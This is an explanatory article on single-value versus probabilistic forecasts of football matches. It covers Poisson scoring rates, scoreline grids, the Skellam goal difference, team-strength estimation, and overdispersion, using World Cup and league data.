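# Single-value and distributional forecasts in sport: scoring spread, upsets and low-scoring games

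## What does a single-value prediction leave out?

A point forecast of a match gives one value, such as a 2–1 scoreline, a winning margin or a winner. A distributional forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome, such as 50% for a home win, 27% for a draw and 23% for an away win. Television pundits and prediction games almost always use point forecasts, while bookmakers and statisticians mostly use distributions. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) cites research going back to 1979 for the view that probability forecasts are better, even in financial terms.

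The difference matters in every sport, but especially in association football (football, for short), where a team usually scores zero, one or two goals and a single lucky goal can settle the match.

### A team that scores 1.8 goals

Suppose a forecaster expects a team to score 1.8 goals in its next match. This scoring rate is the average number of goals the team would score if it could play the same match many times, with the same players against the same opponent. Forecasters estimate the rate from past results, betting odds and the quality of the players. The statistician Achim Zeileis (2026), in *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning*, likens the result to a loaded die whose faces show numbers of goals, some of which come up more often than others.

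Soccermatics' *Unavoidable randomness*, a lesson in football analytics, calculates how likely each number of goals is from the chance of scoring in each minute. If the chance that neither team scores in a given minute is 0.972, the chance of a goalless 95-minute match is 0.972^95, or about 6.7%. The same reasoning works for one team. A team with a 2% chance of scoring in each of 90 minutes averages 1.8 goals per match. Its chance of scoring no goals is 0.98^90, or 16%. Its chance of scoring exactly one is 90 × 0.02 × 0.98^89, or 30%, because the goal could come in any of the 90 minutes, with none in the other 89.

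Cut the minutes into seconds, and the seconds into smaller pieces still, and the answers settle on the Poisson distribution. This is the distribution of a count of events that occur independently at a given rate. Its formula is

P(k goals) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the scoring rate, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). At a rate of 1.8 the team scores no goals about 17% of the time, one goal 30%, two goals 27%, three goals 16%, and four or more 11%.

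Several different numbers can summarize that list. The mean, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is 1.8, a score no team can record. The median, or halfway point, is 2, because the team scores one goal or fewer 46% of the time and two or fewer 73% of the time. The mode, which is the most likely score, is 1. Three forecasters could therefore predict 1.8, 2 and 1 for this team while agreeing on every probability.

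None of those numbers measures the spread, or how widely scores scatter around the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, again weighted by probability. For this team it is 1.8, the same as the mean, as in every Poisson distribution. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.34, and has the advantage of being in goals rather than squared goals. A typical miss is therefore about three quarters the size of the prediction.

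### Goals at the 2018 World Cup

Real scores follow this shape more closely than one might expect, given that the formula ignores tactics, red cards and fatigue. *The Poisson distribution*, a statistics tutorial from the University of Innsbruck, uses the 128 team scores from the 64 matches of the 2018 men's World Cup. The scores have a mean of 1.3, and the table compares them with a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

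| Goals by one team | Team scores (of 128) | Observed share | Poisson share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 48 | 37.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 32 | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The variance of the 128 scores is 1.32, almost the same as the mean. Nguyen (2021), in *Poisson Modeling and Predicting English Premier League Goal Scoring*, found that the Poisson distribution also accurately describes goals per match in England's top division, and that the times between goals behave as the theory requires. But *Soccer matches as experiments* (2009) reports more high scores at the World Cups of 1938 to 2006 than a single Poisson distribution predicts.

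One rate for everybody is of course a fiction, since it treats all the teams as equally strong. The Innsbruck tutorial goes on to give each team its own rate in each match, using bookmakers' odds from before the tournament. Russia's rate for the opening match, against Saudi Arabia, comes out at 1.77, very near the 1.8 of the example. Russia scored five. At that rate a team scores five or more about 3% of the time, which is rare for one team on one afternoon and quite ordinary somewhere among 128 team scores. (The tutorial used the tournament's own results to work out how odds translate into goals, so 1.77 is a fitted value and not a forecast that anyone made beforehand.)

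### What a pick leaves out

Most obviously, a single-value prediction leaves out how often it will be wrong. For the team with a rate of 1.8, "one goal" is the best guess at the exact score, and it is wrong 70% of the time. Guessing both teams' scores is harder still. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, put the chance of the most likely scoreline in a football match at about 10–15%.

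In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) recorded exact-score predictions before each of the last 56 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The betting market's most likely scoreline was right 11 times, or 19.6%. Three forecasters built on a language model were right seven, seven and five times, and a fixed list of common scorelines, which did not depend on who was playing, was right eight times. These counts are too close to rank the forecasters reliably, but every forecaster missed the exact score at least 80% of the time. Counting the market's three most likely scorelines instead of one raised the hits to 23 of 56. A single pick leaves out the other two scorelines, even though the odds already contained them.

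A pick also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Someone who names the home team may think it has a 90% chance of winning or a 40% chance. When the teams are evenly matched, the forecaster has to state a preference they don't have. The blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares a 50-50 forecast to the even line that Las Vegas bookmakers post when their best information is that two teams are equally good, which nobody calls shirking.

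A single-value prediction also leaves out which summary of the distribution it is. A published prediction of "2" for the example team could be the median or a rounded mean, but it cannot be the mode. Whole scorelines are more confusing, because the most likely scoreline can differ from the most likely result. In the records of more than half a million matches that Reade and colleagues consulted, the most common result is a home win, at roughly 48%, while the most common scoreline is a 1–1 draw, at roughly 11%. This happens because home wins are spread across many scorelines, such as 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and 3–1, while draws are spread across few. A forecaster who picks 1–1 may well believe that the home team will probably win, and a reader has no way to tell. Which summary a forecaster should report depends on how the reader will use it.

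Even a clearly labelled mean can mislead, since two teams with the same mean can have different chances of winning. Danny Page's *Exploring Variance in Expected Goals* compares two imaginary teams. Team Coin flips a coin four times and scores a goal for each head, while Team Die rolls a die twelve times and scores a goal for each six. Both average two goals, but Coin can't score more than four, and its standard deviation is 1, against 1.29 for Die. In Page's simulation, Coin wins 40% of the matches, Die wins 36%, and the rest are draws. Occasional scores of five or six goals raise Die's average, but a 6–2 win counts for no more than a 3–2 win.

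In football, analysts rate each shot by its chance of becoming a goal and call the total a team's "expected goals". Brandes, in *Calculating match outcomes*, compares a team that has one shot with an 80% chance, roughly a penalty, with a team that has eight shots at 10% each. Both have 0.8 expected goals, but the eight-shot team fails to score about 43% of the time and the penalty team only 20%. The penalty team wins when it scores and the other team doesn't, which happens in 0.8 × 0.43, or 34%, of matches. Another 39% are draws, and the eight-shot team wins little more than a quarter. If the eight-shot team has a ninth shot, its total rises to 0.9, but the penalty team is still slightly more likely to win, so comparing expected goals would pick the wrong favourite.

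This last problem arises when the two teams' goal distributions have different shapes. It cannot arise when both are Poisson, because the mean of a Poisson distribution determines its spread and everything else about it.

### When the unlikely thing happens

A favourite's loss doesn't by itself show that a distributional forecast was bad, though people often conclude that it does. For the opening match of the 2026 World Cup, Zeileis and his colleagues gave Mexico a scoring rate of 1.9 and South Africa 0.7. They used those rates to build a table of every possible final score, which gave a 65% chance of a Mexican win, 21% for a draw and 14% for a South African win. A 14% chance means that the underdog should win about one in seven such matches, so the forecast would be wrong if the underdog never won.

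Four days later Spain, one of the favourites for the title, drew 0–0 with Cape Verde, who had never before played at a World Cup. *Cape Verde shocks favorite Spain with goalless draw* (2026) reports that Spain dominated for long stretches while the veteran goalkeeper Vozinha made save after save. The example team, with an expected 1.8 goals, fails to score in one match out of six. Even a team expected to score 3, which is very high for football, fails to score in one match out of twenty. Over the tournament's 104 matches, some strong teams were therefore likely to fail to score. BBC Science Focus' *Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science* (2026) set the Spain result beside Zeileis's description of his forecasts as "clearly below 100%, and hence by no means certain".

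Win probabilities should be judged over many games, as the lacrosse analyst Zack Capozzi explains in FlowingData's *Calculating win probabilities* (2022). If a model gives the favourite a 90% chance in each of 100 games, the favourites should win around 90 of them, and something is wrong with the model if they do not. A single loss by one of these favourites does not mean the model is wrong.

A single result carries a little information about a forecast. If one forecaster had given Spain a rate of 1.8 goals and another a rate of 3, a match in which Spain fail to score is about three times as likely at the lower rate, so it counts slightly in that forecast's favour. Five goals in the next match would cancel the advantage. A single result can refute a forecast only if the forecaster had called that result impossible. Otherwise, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019)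 argues, a single match cannot show which of two probability forecasts was better, because nobody ever learns the true probabilities. Similarly, Zeileis's team made Spain favourites to win the tournament at 14.5%, and Spain's win does not prove that figure right.

### The case for a pick

People ask for a single pick because a prediction such as "two–one to the home side" is easy to remember, argue about and check after the match. A list of thirty scorelines with a small percentage against each is harder to use in these ways. Reade and colleagues suggest that the pleasure of making a distinct pick outweighs any benefit people would get from spreading small probabilities over many scores, and the public's habits support this. Superbru, a website of sports prediction games, claimed more than 1.5 million users in 2019. On the Betfair betting exchange, customers staked about 20p on the exact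 score of an important match for every £1 they staked on the result.

Score-prediction games also give partial credit for inexact picks, which makes up, after the match, for a little of what a single predicted score leaves out. In the BBC's contest between the former footballer Mark Lawrenson and a weekly guest, an exact score earned 40 points and a correct result earned 10. Superbru awards some points for a near miss.

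Picks also contain useful information. Reade and colleagues tested whether different forecasts of Premier League scorelines could improve on one another. The probability forecasts tended to contain more useful information, but the picks of pundits and ordinary players generally added something to them. A person who picks 2–0 may know about an injury that the statistical model leaves out.

A single-value prediction can also be a scoring rate instead of a scoreline. A rate of 1.8 goals per match is useless as a guess at the score, but anyone who assumes a Poisson distribution can use it to calculate the probability of every score. A prediction of "one goal" doesn't allow this, because one goal is the most likely score at every rate between 1 and 2.

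## How do two scoring rates become the chances of a win, a draw and a loss?

A scoring rate gives one team's chances of scoring no goals, one goal, two goals and so on, so a forecaster needs a rate for each team and a way to combine them. The usual method starts with each team's strength in attack and defence and the benefit of playing at home. The forecaster uses these to work out the two scoring rates, multiplies the two Poisson distributions together to get the probability of every final score, and adds up the probabilities of the scores that give a home win, a draw or an away win. Estimating the strengths is the hard part, since the rest is arithmetic that fits in a small spreadsheet.

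### A strength for each team

In *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results in Euro 2020*, Penn and Donnelly (2022) trace the use of the Poisson distribution for football goals back to 1951. Later authors rejected it in favour of the negative binomial, which has a wider spread. In *Modelling association football scores*, Maher (1982) returned to the Poisson and gave every team its own attacking and defensive strength, so that a team's scoring rate depended on its opponent. Maher compared predicted scores with actual ones and found that two independent Poisson distributions, one for each team, described football scores reasonably accurately, with some small systematic errors.

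Penn and Donnelly use the model in its simplest form:

rate of A against B = attack of A × vulnerability of B

Vulnerability is a team's tendency to concede. If A has an attacking strength of 2 and B has a vulnerability of 0.9, A's scoring rate is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Forecasters who include home advantage multiply by one more number.

Statisticians usually write the same thing in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With λ for the home team's rate and μ for the away team's, the version in Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2025), *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, is

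log λ = c + h + attack(home) + defence(away)

log μ = c + attack(away) + defence(home)

where c sets the general level of scoring and h is the home advantage. A good defence has a low number here, because it lowers the opponent's rate. To get back to goals, the forecaster raises e to the power of the sum. Each term then raises or lowers the rate by a percentage, and no combination of terms can produce a negative number of goals.

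Adding 0.1 to every team's attack strength and subtracting 0.1 from every team's defence strength leaves all the scoring rates unchanged, so the forecaster has to choose a zero point by convention. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues make the attack strengths add up to zero, and the defence strengths too. Other analysts set one team's strengths to zero.

Home advantage is the easiest term to estimate. In a full league season each pair of teams meets once at each ground, so the estimate is total home goals divided by total away goals. *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence in the English Premier League* (Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues, 2026) lists the averages for three seasons. In 2018–19 home teams averaged 1.57 goals and away teams 1.25, so home teams scored 26% more. In 2020–21, when the pandemic kept almost all spectators out, the averages were 1.35 and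 1.34, and the advantage almost disappeared. By 2023–24 the averages were 1.80 and 1.48, an advantage of 22%. Using the 2018–19 figure to forecast matches in 2020–21 would have overrated every home team.

### Working back from results

Forecasters infer a team's attacking strength from past scores because they can't observe it directly. For any trial set of strengths, the model gives a Poisson probability for each past score. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of results. In maximum likelihood estimation, a computer searches for the strengths that make this likelihood as large as possible.

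Penn and Donnelly show that the best-fitting strengths have a simple property. Over the matches in the data, the number of goals the model expects a team to score equals the number the team did score, and the same goes for goals conceded. It follows that

attack of A = goals scored by A ÷ total vulnerability of the opponents A faced

with each opponent counted once per match. A team that scored 20 goals against opponents whose vulnerabilities add up to 10 has an attacking strength of 2. If the same 20 goals had come against leakier defences, adding up to 12.5, its strength would be 1.6. The vulnerabilities depend on the attacking strengths in the same way, so the computer has to solve for all the teams at once.

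When one team is far worse than the rest, this formula can distort the ratings of the teams that play it. Penn and Donnelly fitted the model to matches between European national teams from July 2018 to May 2021, and San Marino was by far the most vulnerable team. A very vulnerable opponent adds a lot to the total in the formula, so one or two matches against San Marino could swing a team's rating. Cyprus was overrated because it had scored 9 goals in two such matches, 36% of all its goals in the data. England and Belgium were underrated because the model predicted they would average 8.8 and 9.1 goals against San Marino, but they had averaged only 5.0 and 6.5. Penn and Donnelly dropped San Marino's matches and refitted the model. Their forecasts later won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction competition for Euro 2020, the European championship played in 2021.

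The forecaster also has to decide how far back to look. Including older matches reduces the effect of luck, but those matches describe teams that have since changed players and managers. Penn and Donnelly used matches from the day after the 2018 World Cup onwards, reasoning that national teams often rebuild after a big tournament. They later found that the best starting date would have been in October 2018, less than three months after the date they chose.

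Macrì-Demartino and colleagues divide the past into periods and use each team's strength in one period as the starting guess for the next, which avoids a sharp cut-off. The weight the model gives that guess depends on how well it agrees with the new results, and can differ between attack and defence. After a busy transfer window, for instance, the model can reduce the weight of the old strengths more quickly.

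### From strengths to two rates

Soccermatics' *Simulating results* fits a model like Maher's to the first 370 of the 380 matches in the 2021–22 Premier League season, with Arsenal's strengths set to zero. The fitted strengths are enough to calculate the scoring rates for any fixture. For example, West Ham's rate at home to Brentford comes from four terms.

| Term | Logarithm | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
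| General level | 0.247 | 1.28 |
| Home advantage | 0.150 | 1.16 |
| West Ham's attack | 0.040 | 1.04 |
| Brentford's defence | 0.130 | 1.14 |
| West Ham's scoring rate | 0.567 | 1.76 |

The general level of 1.28 goals is the average a team with Arsenal's attack would score away from home against a team with Arsenal's defence. West Ham's attack was 4% better than Arsenal's, and Brentford conceded 14% more than Arsenal would have. Brentford had no home advantage, so their rate is 1.28 × 0.85 × 1.03, or 1.12. Rounded to one decimal place, the rates are 1.8 for West Ham and 1.1 for Brentford.

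These estimates are less precise than they look. Even with nearly a full season of results, the 95% confidence interval for West Ham's attack runs from 28% worse than Arsenal's to 50% better. Home advantage is estimated from every match in the league, but it could still be anywhere from 3% to 31%. National teams play fewer matches. Penn and Donnelly estimated 108 strengths from 1,378 data points, and the confidence intervals of most pairs of teams overlapped.

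### The scoreline grid

Take a home team with a rate of 1.8 and an away team with a rate of 1.1. If the two scores are independent, the probability of any scoreline is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

P(home i, away j) = (λ^i × e^(−λ) / i!) × (μ^j × e^(−μ) / j!)

The home team scores exactly one goal 29.8% of the time, and the away team 36.6% of the time. The chance of a 1–1 draw is therefore 0.298 × 0.366, or 10.9%. The same multiplication for every pair of scores fills the scoreline grid below. The rows are the home team's goals, the columns are the away team's, and the entries are percentages.

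| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 | Away 4 | Away 5+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| 5+ | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
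| Total | 33.3 | 36.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 100 |

The draws lie on the diagonal that starts at 0–0 in the top left, and their probabilities add up to 23.1%. The cells below the diagonal are wins for the home team, which is the stronger side, and add up to 53.8%. The cells above it are away wins and also add up to 23.1%.

The grid is infinite in principle, because a Poisson distribution gives some probability to any number of goals. Forecasters therefore cut it off and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) stops at 14 goals per team. This is more than enough, since a team with a scoring rate of 1.8 scores nine or more goals only about once in 9,000 matches.

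Errors in the rates matter much more. If the home team's true rate is 1.6 goals instead of 1.8, its chance of winning falls from 54% to 49%, and if the true rate is 2.0, the chance rises to 58%. An error of 0.2 goals is well within the uncertainty of the Premier League estimates, so the decimal places in a published win probability are unreliable.

The multiplication assumes that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution and that neither team's score affects the other's. Penn and Donnelly point out that a team's total is still Poisson if its chance of scoring varies during the match, as it does when defenders tire, so long as one goal doesn't alter the chance of the next. Real teams do change their play after a goal, and later models correct for this and for scores that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

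Some forecasters skip the goals and predict the three results directly from the difference between the teams. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues prefer to model goals, because using only wins, draws and losses ignores the margins and can give a wrong estimate of how strong the teams are. The grid also gives the chances of other outcomes, such as both teams scoring (56% in the example match) or three or more goals in total (55%).

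### A likely win and a likely 1–1

The most likely scoreline in the grid is 1–1, at 10.9%, followed by 1–0 at 9.9% and 2–1 at 9.8%. The most likely result, however, is a home win, by a wide margin, and records of real matches show the same mismatch. The 1–1 scoreline makes up nearly half the chance of a draw, whereas the five most likely home wins (1–0, 2–1, 2–0, 3–1 and 3–0) have a combined chance of 40%, though none reaches 10%.

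When the two scores are independent, the most likely scoreline combines each team's most likely number of goals, so it is 1–1 whenever both scoring rates are between 1 and 2. This is true even when one team's rate is just under 2 and the other's is just over 1, although the favourite then wins about 60% of the time. All six Premier League averages that Nolan and colleagues report are between 1 and 2.

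Within weeks of starting to publish predicted scores, forecasters at the University of Reading found that their model kept predicting 1–1, almost every time with a probability of about 11% (*Another 1-1 draw*, 2018). Real matches end 1–1 about that often, so the probabilities were reasonable, although the predictions were not very interesting to read.

A small change in one scoring rate can change which scoreline is most likely. The University of Innsbruck tutorial gives France a rate of 1.60 and Croatia 0.95 for the 2018 World Cup final, which makes France 52% likely to win in normal time. Because Croatia's rate is just below 1, its most likely score is zero, and the most likely result is 1–0 to France at 12.4%, followed by 1–1 at 11.9%. If Croatia's rate were just above 1, 1–1 would be the most likely result. France won 4–2, a scoreline with a probability of about 1% in the grid.

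### The goal difference

To forecast only the result, the forecaster needs just the goal difference, which is the home team's goals minus the away team's. Adding the probabilities along each diagonal of the grid gives the probability of each difference. For the match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1, these probabilities are as follows.

| Home team's goal difference | Probability |
|---|---|
| +4 or more | 5.2% |
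| +3 | 8.6% |
| +2 | 16.5% |
| +1 | 23.5% |
| 0 | 23.1% |
| −1 | 14.4% |
| −2 | 6.1% |
| −3 | 2.0% |
| −4 or less | 0.6% |

A one-goal home win is slightly likelier than a draw, even though 1–1 is the likeliest scoreline.

The difference between two independent Poisson counts follows the Skellam distribution, which John Skellam published in 1946. Its formula is

P(difference = d) = e^(−(λ+μ)) × (λ/μ)^(d/2) × I_d(2√(λμ))

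The last factor, I_d, is a modified Bessel function, a standard infinite sum that statistical software has built in. For a draw, d is zero and the formula reduces to something a pocket calculator can manage:

P(draw) = e^(−(λ+μ)) × (1 + λμ + (λμ)²/4 + (λμ)³/36 + …)

Each term in the brackets corresponds to one drawn score: 1 to 0–0, λμ to 1–1, (λμ)²/4 to 2–2, and so on. With rates of 1.8 and 1.1, λμ is 1.98, the bracket comes to 4.20, and e^(−2.9) is 0.055. Multiplying the last two gives a 23.1% chance of a draw, as in the grid. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) derives all three match probabilities from the Skellam distribution in this way, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin use the distribution alongside their grids.

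The Bessel function has the same value for a lead of d goals as for a deficit of d goals, so the probability of winning by d goals is (λ/μ)^d times the probability of losing by d. In the example λ/μ is 1.64, so the home team is 1.64 times as likely to win by one goal as to lose by one. The ratio rises to 2.7 for two goals and 4.4 for three. The better team's advantage grows with the margin, but most matches are drawn or decided by one goal.

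The Skellam distribution has a mean of λ − μ, which is 0.7 goals here, and a variance of λ + μ, which is 2.9. The variances add because luck on either side can push the goal difference up or down. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.70 goals, more than twice the better team's expected lead, which is why that team still fails to win 46% of the time.

### Other sources for the rates

The grid works the same way wherever the two rates come from. The Innsbruck tutorial converts bookmakers' odds into an ability for each team. The logarithm of a team's rate is 0.213 plus 0.413 times the difference between the logarithm of its ability and that of its opponent's. Two equal teams each get a rate of 1.24.

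Shelopugin and Sirotkin predict each team's expected goals with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their model uses 52 inputs, such as goals scored and conceded in recent matches, days of rest, the venue and the league. The two predictions serve as λ and μ.

National teams pose a particular problem, since many of them have hardly ever played one another. Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction of Elo Rating Histories*, therefore don't estimate an attack and a defence for each country. They start from Elo ratings, a system invented for chess that gives each team one number and updates it after every match:

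new rating = old rating + K × G × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the ratings. K ranges from 20 for a friendly to 60 for a World Cup match, depending on the match's importance, and G increases with the winning margin. At a neutral ground, a team rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. It gains 14 points if it wins a World Cup match by one goal and drops 46 if it loses by one.

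In the simpler version of Rezaei and Samadi's model, the logarithm of a team's scoring rate rises by 0.00146 for each point of its Elo lead, and its opponent's falls by the same amount. Compared with no lead, a lead of 100 points means about 16% more goals for the stronger team and 14% fewer for the weaker one. Further terms allow for neutral grounds and for the goals each team has scored and conceded in its last six matches. Rezaei and Samadi calculate the probability of every scoreline up to eight goals a side, then add up those that give a win, a draw and a loss.

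Their worked example is Spain against Morocco, with ratings of 2,123 and 1,923 and scoring rates of 1.68 and 0.89. They print a 63.1% chance of a Spanish win, 22.6% for a draw and 14.3% for a Moroccan win. But adding up the grid for those rates with their own formula gives 56%, 24% and 20%, so the printed figures overstate Spain's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points.

The fuller version also uses past ratings, since two teams can have the same rating today although one has been rising for months and the other falling. For each match, Rezaei and Samadi take the Elo difference in the current month and in each of the five months before. Ratings change slowly, so the six differences are nearly the same, and a regression on all six could give erratic weights. To avoid this, they first reduce the six to fewer numbers. They sort past matches into home wins, draws and away wins, and look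 for the weighted combination of the six differences whose average varies most between the groups. This technique, sliced inverse regression, can find at most two useful combinations when there are three groups. A related technique, sliced average variance estimation, also compares how widely the differences vary within each group, which may help to identify draws, since these tend to come from evenly matched teams.

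The resulting one or two numbers replace the current Elo difference in the formulas for the two rates. Rezaei and Samadi then fill in and add up the grid as before. They used this version to forecast the 2026 World Cup.

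## Where does the spread in scores come from, and is the Poisson model wide enough?

The scoreline grid treats each scoring rate as known. If the rate is fixed at 1.8 goals, the score varies only through chance, such as a shot hitting the post or a goalkeeper slipping. But a forecaster is also unsure of the rate. A striker may drop out during the warm-up, a manager may settle for a draw, and the team strengths are estimates from a few dozen matches. This uncertainty makes very low and very high scores more likely than a Poisson distribution predicts, an effect called overdispersion. In top men's leagues, the effect is small once the forecaster knows who is playing. A clearer fault of the independent Poisson model in these leagues is that it predicts too few draws.

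### An uncertain scoring rate

Suppose a team's scoring rate is 2.6 goals a match if its best striker plays and 1.0 if he doesn't, and he has an even chance of playing. The rate then has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The team fails to score 7% of the time with the striker and 37% without him, so 22% overall, compared with 17% for a team with a fixed rate of 1.8. The uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance of scoring five or more, from 3.6% to 6.3%.

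The variance follows a simple rule. At a known rate λ, a Poisson score has mean λ and variance λ, so the average of its square is λ + λ². When the rate itself varies, the average squared score is the mean of λ plus the mean of λ². The mean of λ² equals the square of the mean rate plus the variance of the rate. Subtracting the square of the mean score, which is the same as the mean rate, leaves

variance of the score = mean rate + variance of the rate

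In the example, the variance is 1.8 + 0.8², or 2.44, which raises the standard deviation from 1.34 goals to 1.56. Chance within the match still accounts for about three quarters of the variance, even though the forecaster is very unsure of the rate. If the standard deviation of the rate were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the variance would be 1.96.

### From a gamma distribution to the negative binomial

The rule for the variance works for any distribution of rates, but the probability of each score depends on the shape of that distribution. Statisticians usually choose the gamma distribution, which has no negative values and has a longer tail on the high side. Its shape parameter r is the squared mean divided by the variance, and its scale parameter θ is the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.64, r is 5.06 and θ is 0.356.

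To get the chance of k goals, the forecaster weights the Poisson probability at each rate by how plausible that rate is, and adds up over all rates:

P(k) = ∫ [λ^k e^(−λ) / k!] × [λ^(r−1) e^(−λ/θ) / (Γ(r) θ^r)] dλ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The powers of λ combine into λ^(k+r−1) and the exponentials into e^(−λ(1+1/θ)), which leaves a standard integral. The result is the negative binomial distribution:

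P(k) = [Γ(r+k) / (k! Γ(r))] × [1/(1+θ)]^r × [θ/(1+θ)]^k

Its mean is rθ, or 1.8, and its variance is rθ(1+θ), or 2.44, as the rule requires.

| Goals | Rate known to be 1.8 (Poisson) | Rate with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.8 (negative binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 16.1% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 5 or more | 3.6% | 6.1% |

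The same mathematics applies when a statistician pools past scores from many teams, each with its own scoring rate. The variance of the pooled scores equals the mean rate plus the variance of the rates across teams. In *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, Skinner and Freeman (2009) fitted a negative binomial distribution to World Cup scores from 1938 to 2006 and worked out which mixture of scoring rates would have produced it. They warn that the mixture may look too wide, partly because average scores fell over those decades.

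### Too many high scores

Greenhough, Birch and colleagues examined more than 135,000 domestic matches played in 169 countries between 1999 and 2001 in *Football goal distributions and extremal statistics* (2002). Neither the Poisson nor the negative binomial fitted the whole range of scores. Both underestimated how often high scores occurred, starting at about six goals for one team or nine in the match. Distributions from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest value in each of many large samples, fitted better. But the Poisson or negative binomial was good enough for 13,000 matches from England's top division and 5,000 from the FA Cup, played between 1970 and 2001.

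Greenhough and colleagues suggest that the difference may simply come from pooling teams. Scores that are Poisson for each team could become negative binomial when pooled within a country, and spread even wider when pooled across 169 countries. They found it more interesting that something in the game itself might make high scores more likely, but they did not have enough data to decide between the two explanations.

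*Self-affirmation model for football goal distributions* (Bittner, Nußbaumer and colleagues, 2007) found the same kind of excess in German leagues and World Cup qualifying. Its fitted negative binomials imply the following gaps between variance and mean.

| Competition | Matches (approx.) | Variance above mean, home goals | Variance above mean, away goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga (West German, later German, top division), 1963–2005 | 12,800 | 12% | 10% |
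| Oberliga (East German top division), 1949–1991 | 7,700 | 20% | 16% |
| World Cup qualifying, 1930–2002 | 3,400 | 59% | 61% |
| Women's Bundesliga, 1997–2005 | 1,050 | 82% | 85% |

The example team with an uncertain rate has a variance 36% above its mean. That is three times the excess for home teams in the Bundesliga, even though the Bundesliga figure pools champions with relegated sides over four decades. A standard deviation of 0.8 in the rate would therefore be very cautious for one match between two familiar clubs, but more reasonable for an international qualifier between teams the forecaster hardly knows.

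### Do goals encourage goals?

Bittner and colleagues explain the excess by what they call self-affirmation, meaning that scoring a goal makes a team more likely to score again. They divide a match into 90 steps and let each goal raise the team's chance of scoring in every later step. In the version that fitted best overall, each goal multiplies that chance by a fixed factor. For a Bundesliga home team, the starting chance is 2.0% per minute and the factor is 1.07. For a home team in the women's league, they are 1.7% and 1.32, so after three goals its chance of scoring per minute would be more than double what it was at the start.

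The negative binomial and the multiplying model fit Bundesliga home goals much better than the Poisson does. Chi-squared per degree of freedom was 1.1 for the negative binomial, 1.3 for the multiplying model and 9.2 for the Poisson. A value close to 1 means the gaps between model and data are no larger than chance would cause.

A good fit to final scores doesn't prove that scoring a goal makes further goals more likely. In a second version of the model, each goal adds a fixed amount to the chance of scoring. Bittner and colleagues show that this version approaches the negative binomial as the time steps get shorter. But a league of unequal teams whose scoring rates follow a gamma distribution produces the same negative binomial, even if goals have no effect on later scoring. Greenhough and colleagues note that Maher pointed this out in 1982. Bittner and colleagues object that the rates they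 fitted to different seasons don't look gamma-distributed. That is evidence against the gamma distribution, but pooling unequal teams widens the spread of scores whatever distribution their rates follow.

To tell the two explanations apart, a forecaster needs to estimate before each match how many goals each team should score. Heuer and Rubner (2012), in *How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?*, call such an estimate essential for finding out whether earlier events in a match affect later ones.

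Heuer, Müller and Rubner (2010), in *Soccer*, had already run a test of this kind on 20 Bundesliga seasons between 1987 and 2008. For each match, they estimated both teams' scoring rates from the other 33 matches each team played that season. They used each rate to give a Poisson distribution and added the distributions together. The total matched the real distribution of goals per team up to eight goals. When they allowed only for home advantage and treated the teams as otherwise equal, the model predicted too few high scores, as in the older studies. In the Bundesliga, then, differences between teams account for the excess of high scores without any effect of encouragement.

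None of these studies applies the same test to the women's league or World Cup qualifying, where the excess is much larger. But Bittner and colleagues themselves suggest unequal skill as a plausible reason in both cases, because any country can enter the qualifiers and two or three clubs had most of the best women players. They also cite evidence that teams score more often as a match goes on, but tired defenders could cause that too, without making the total any less Poisson.

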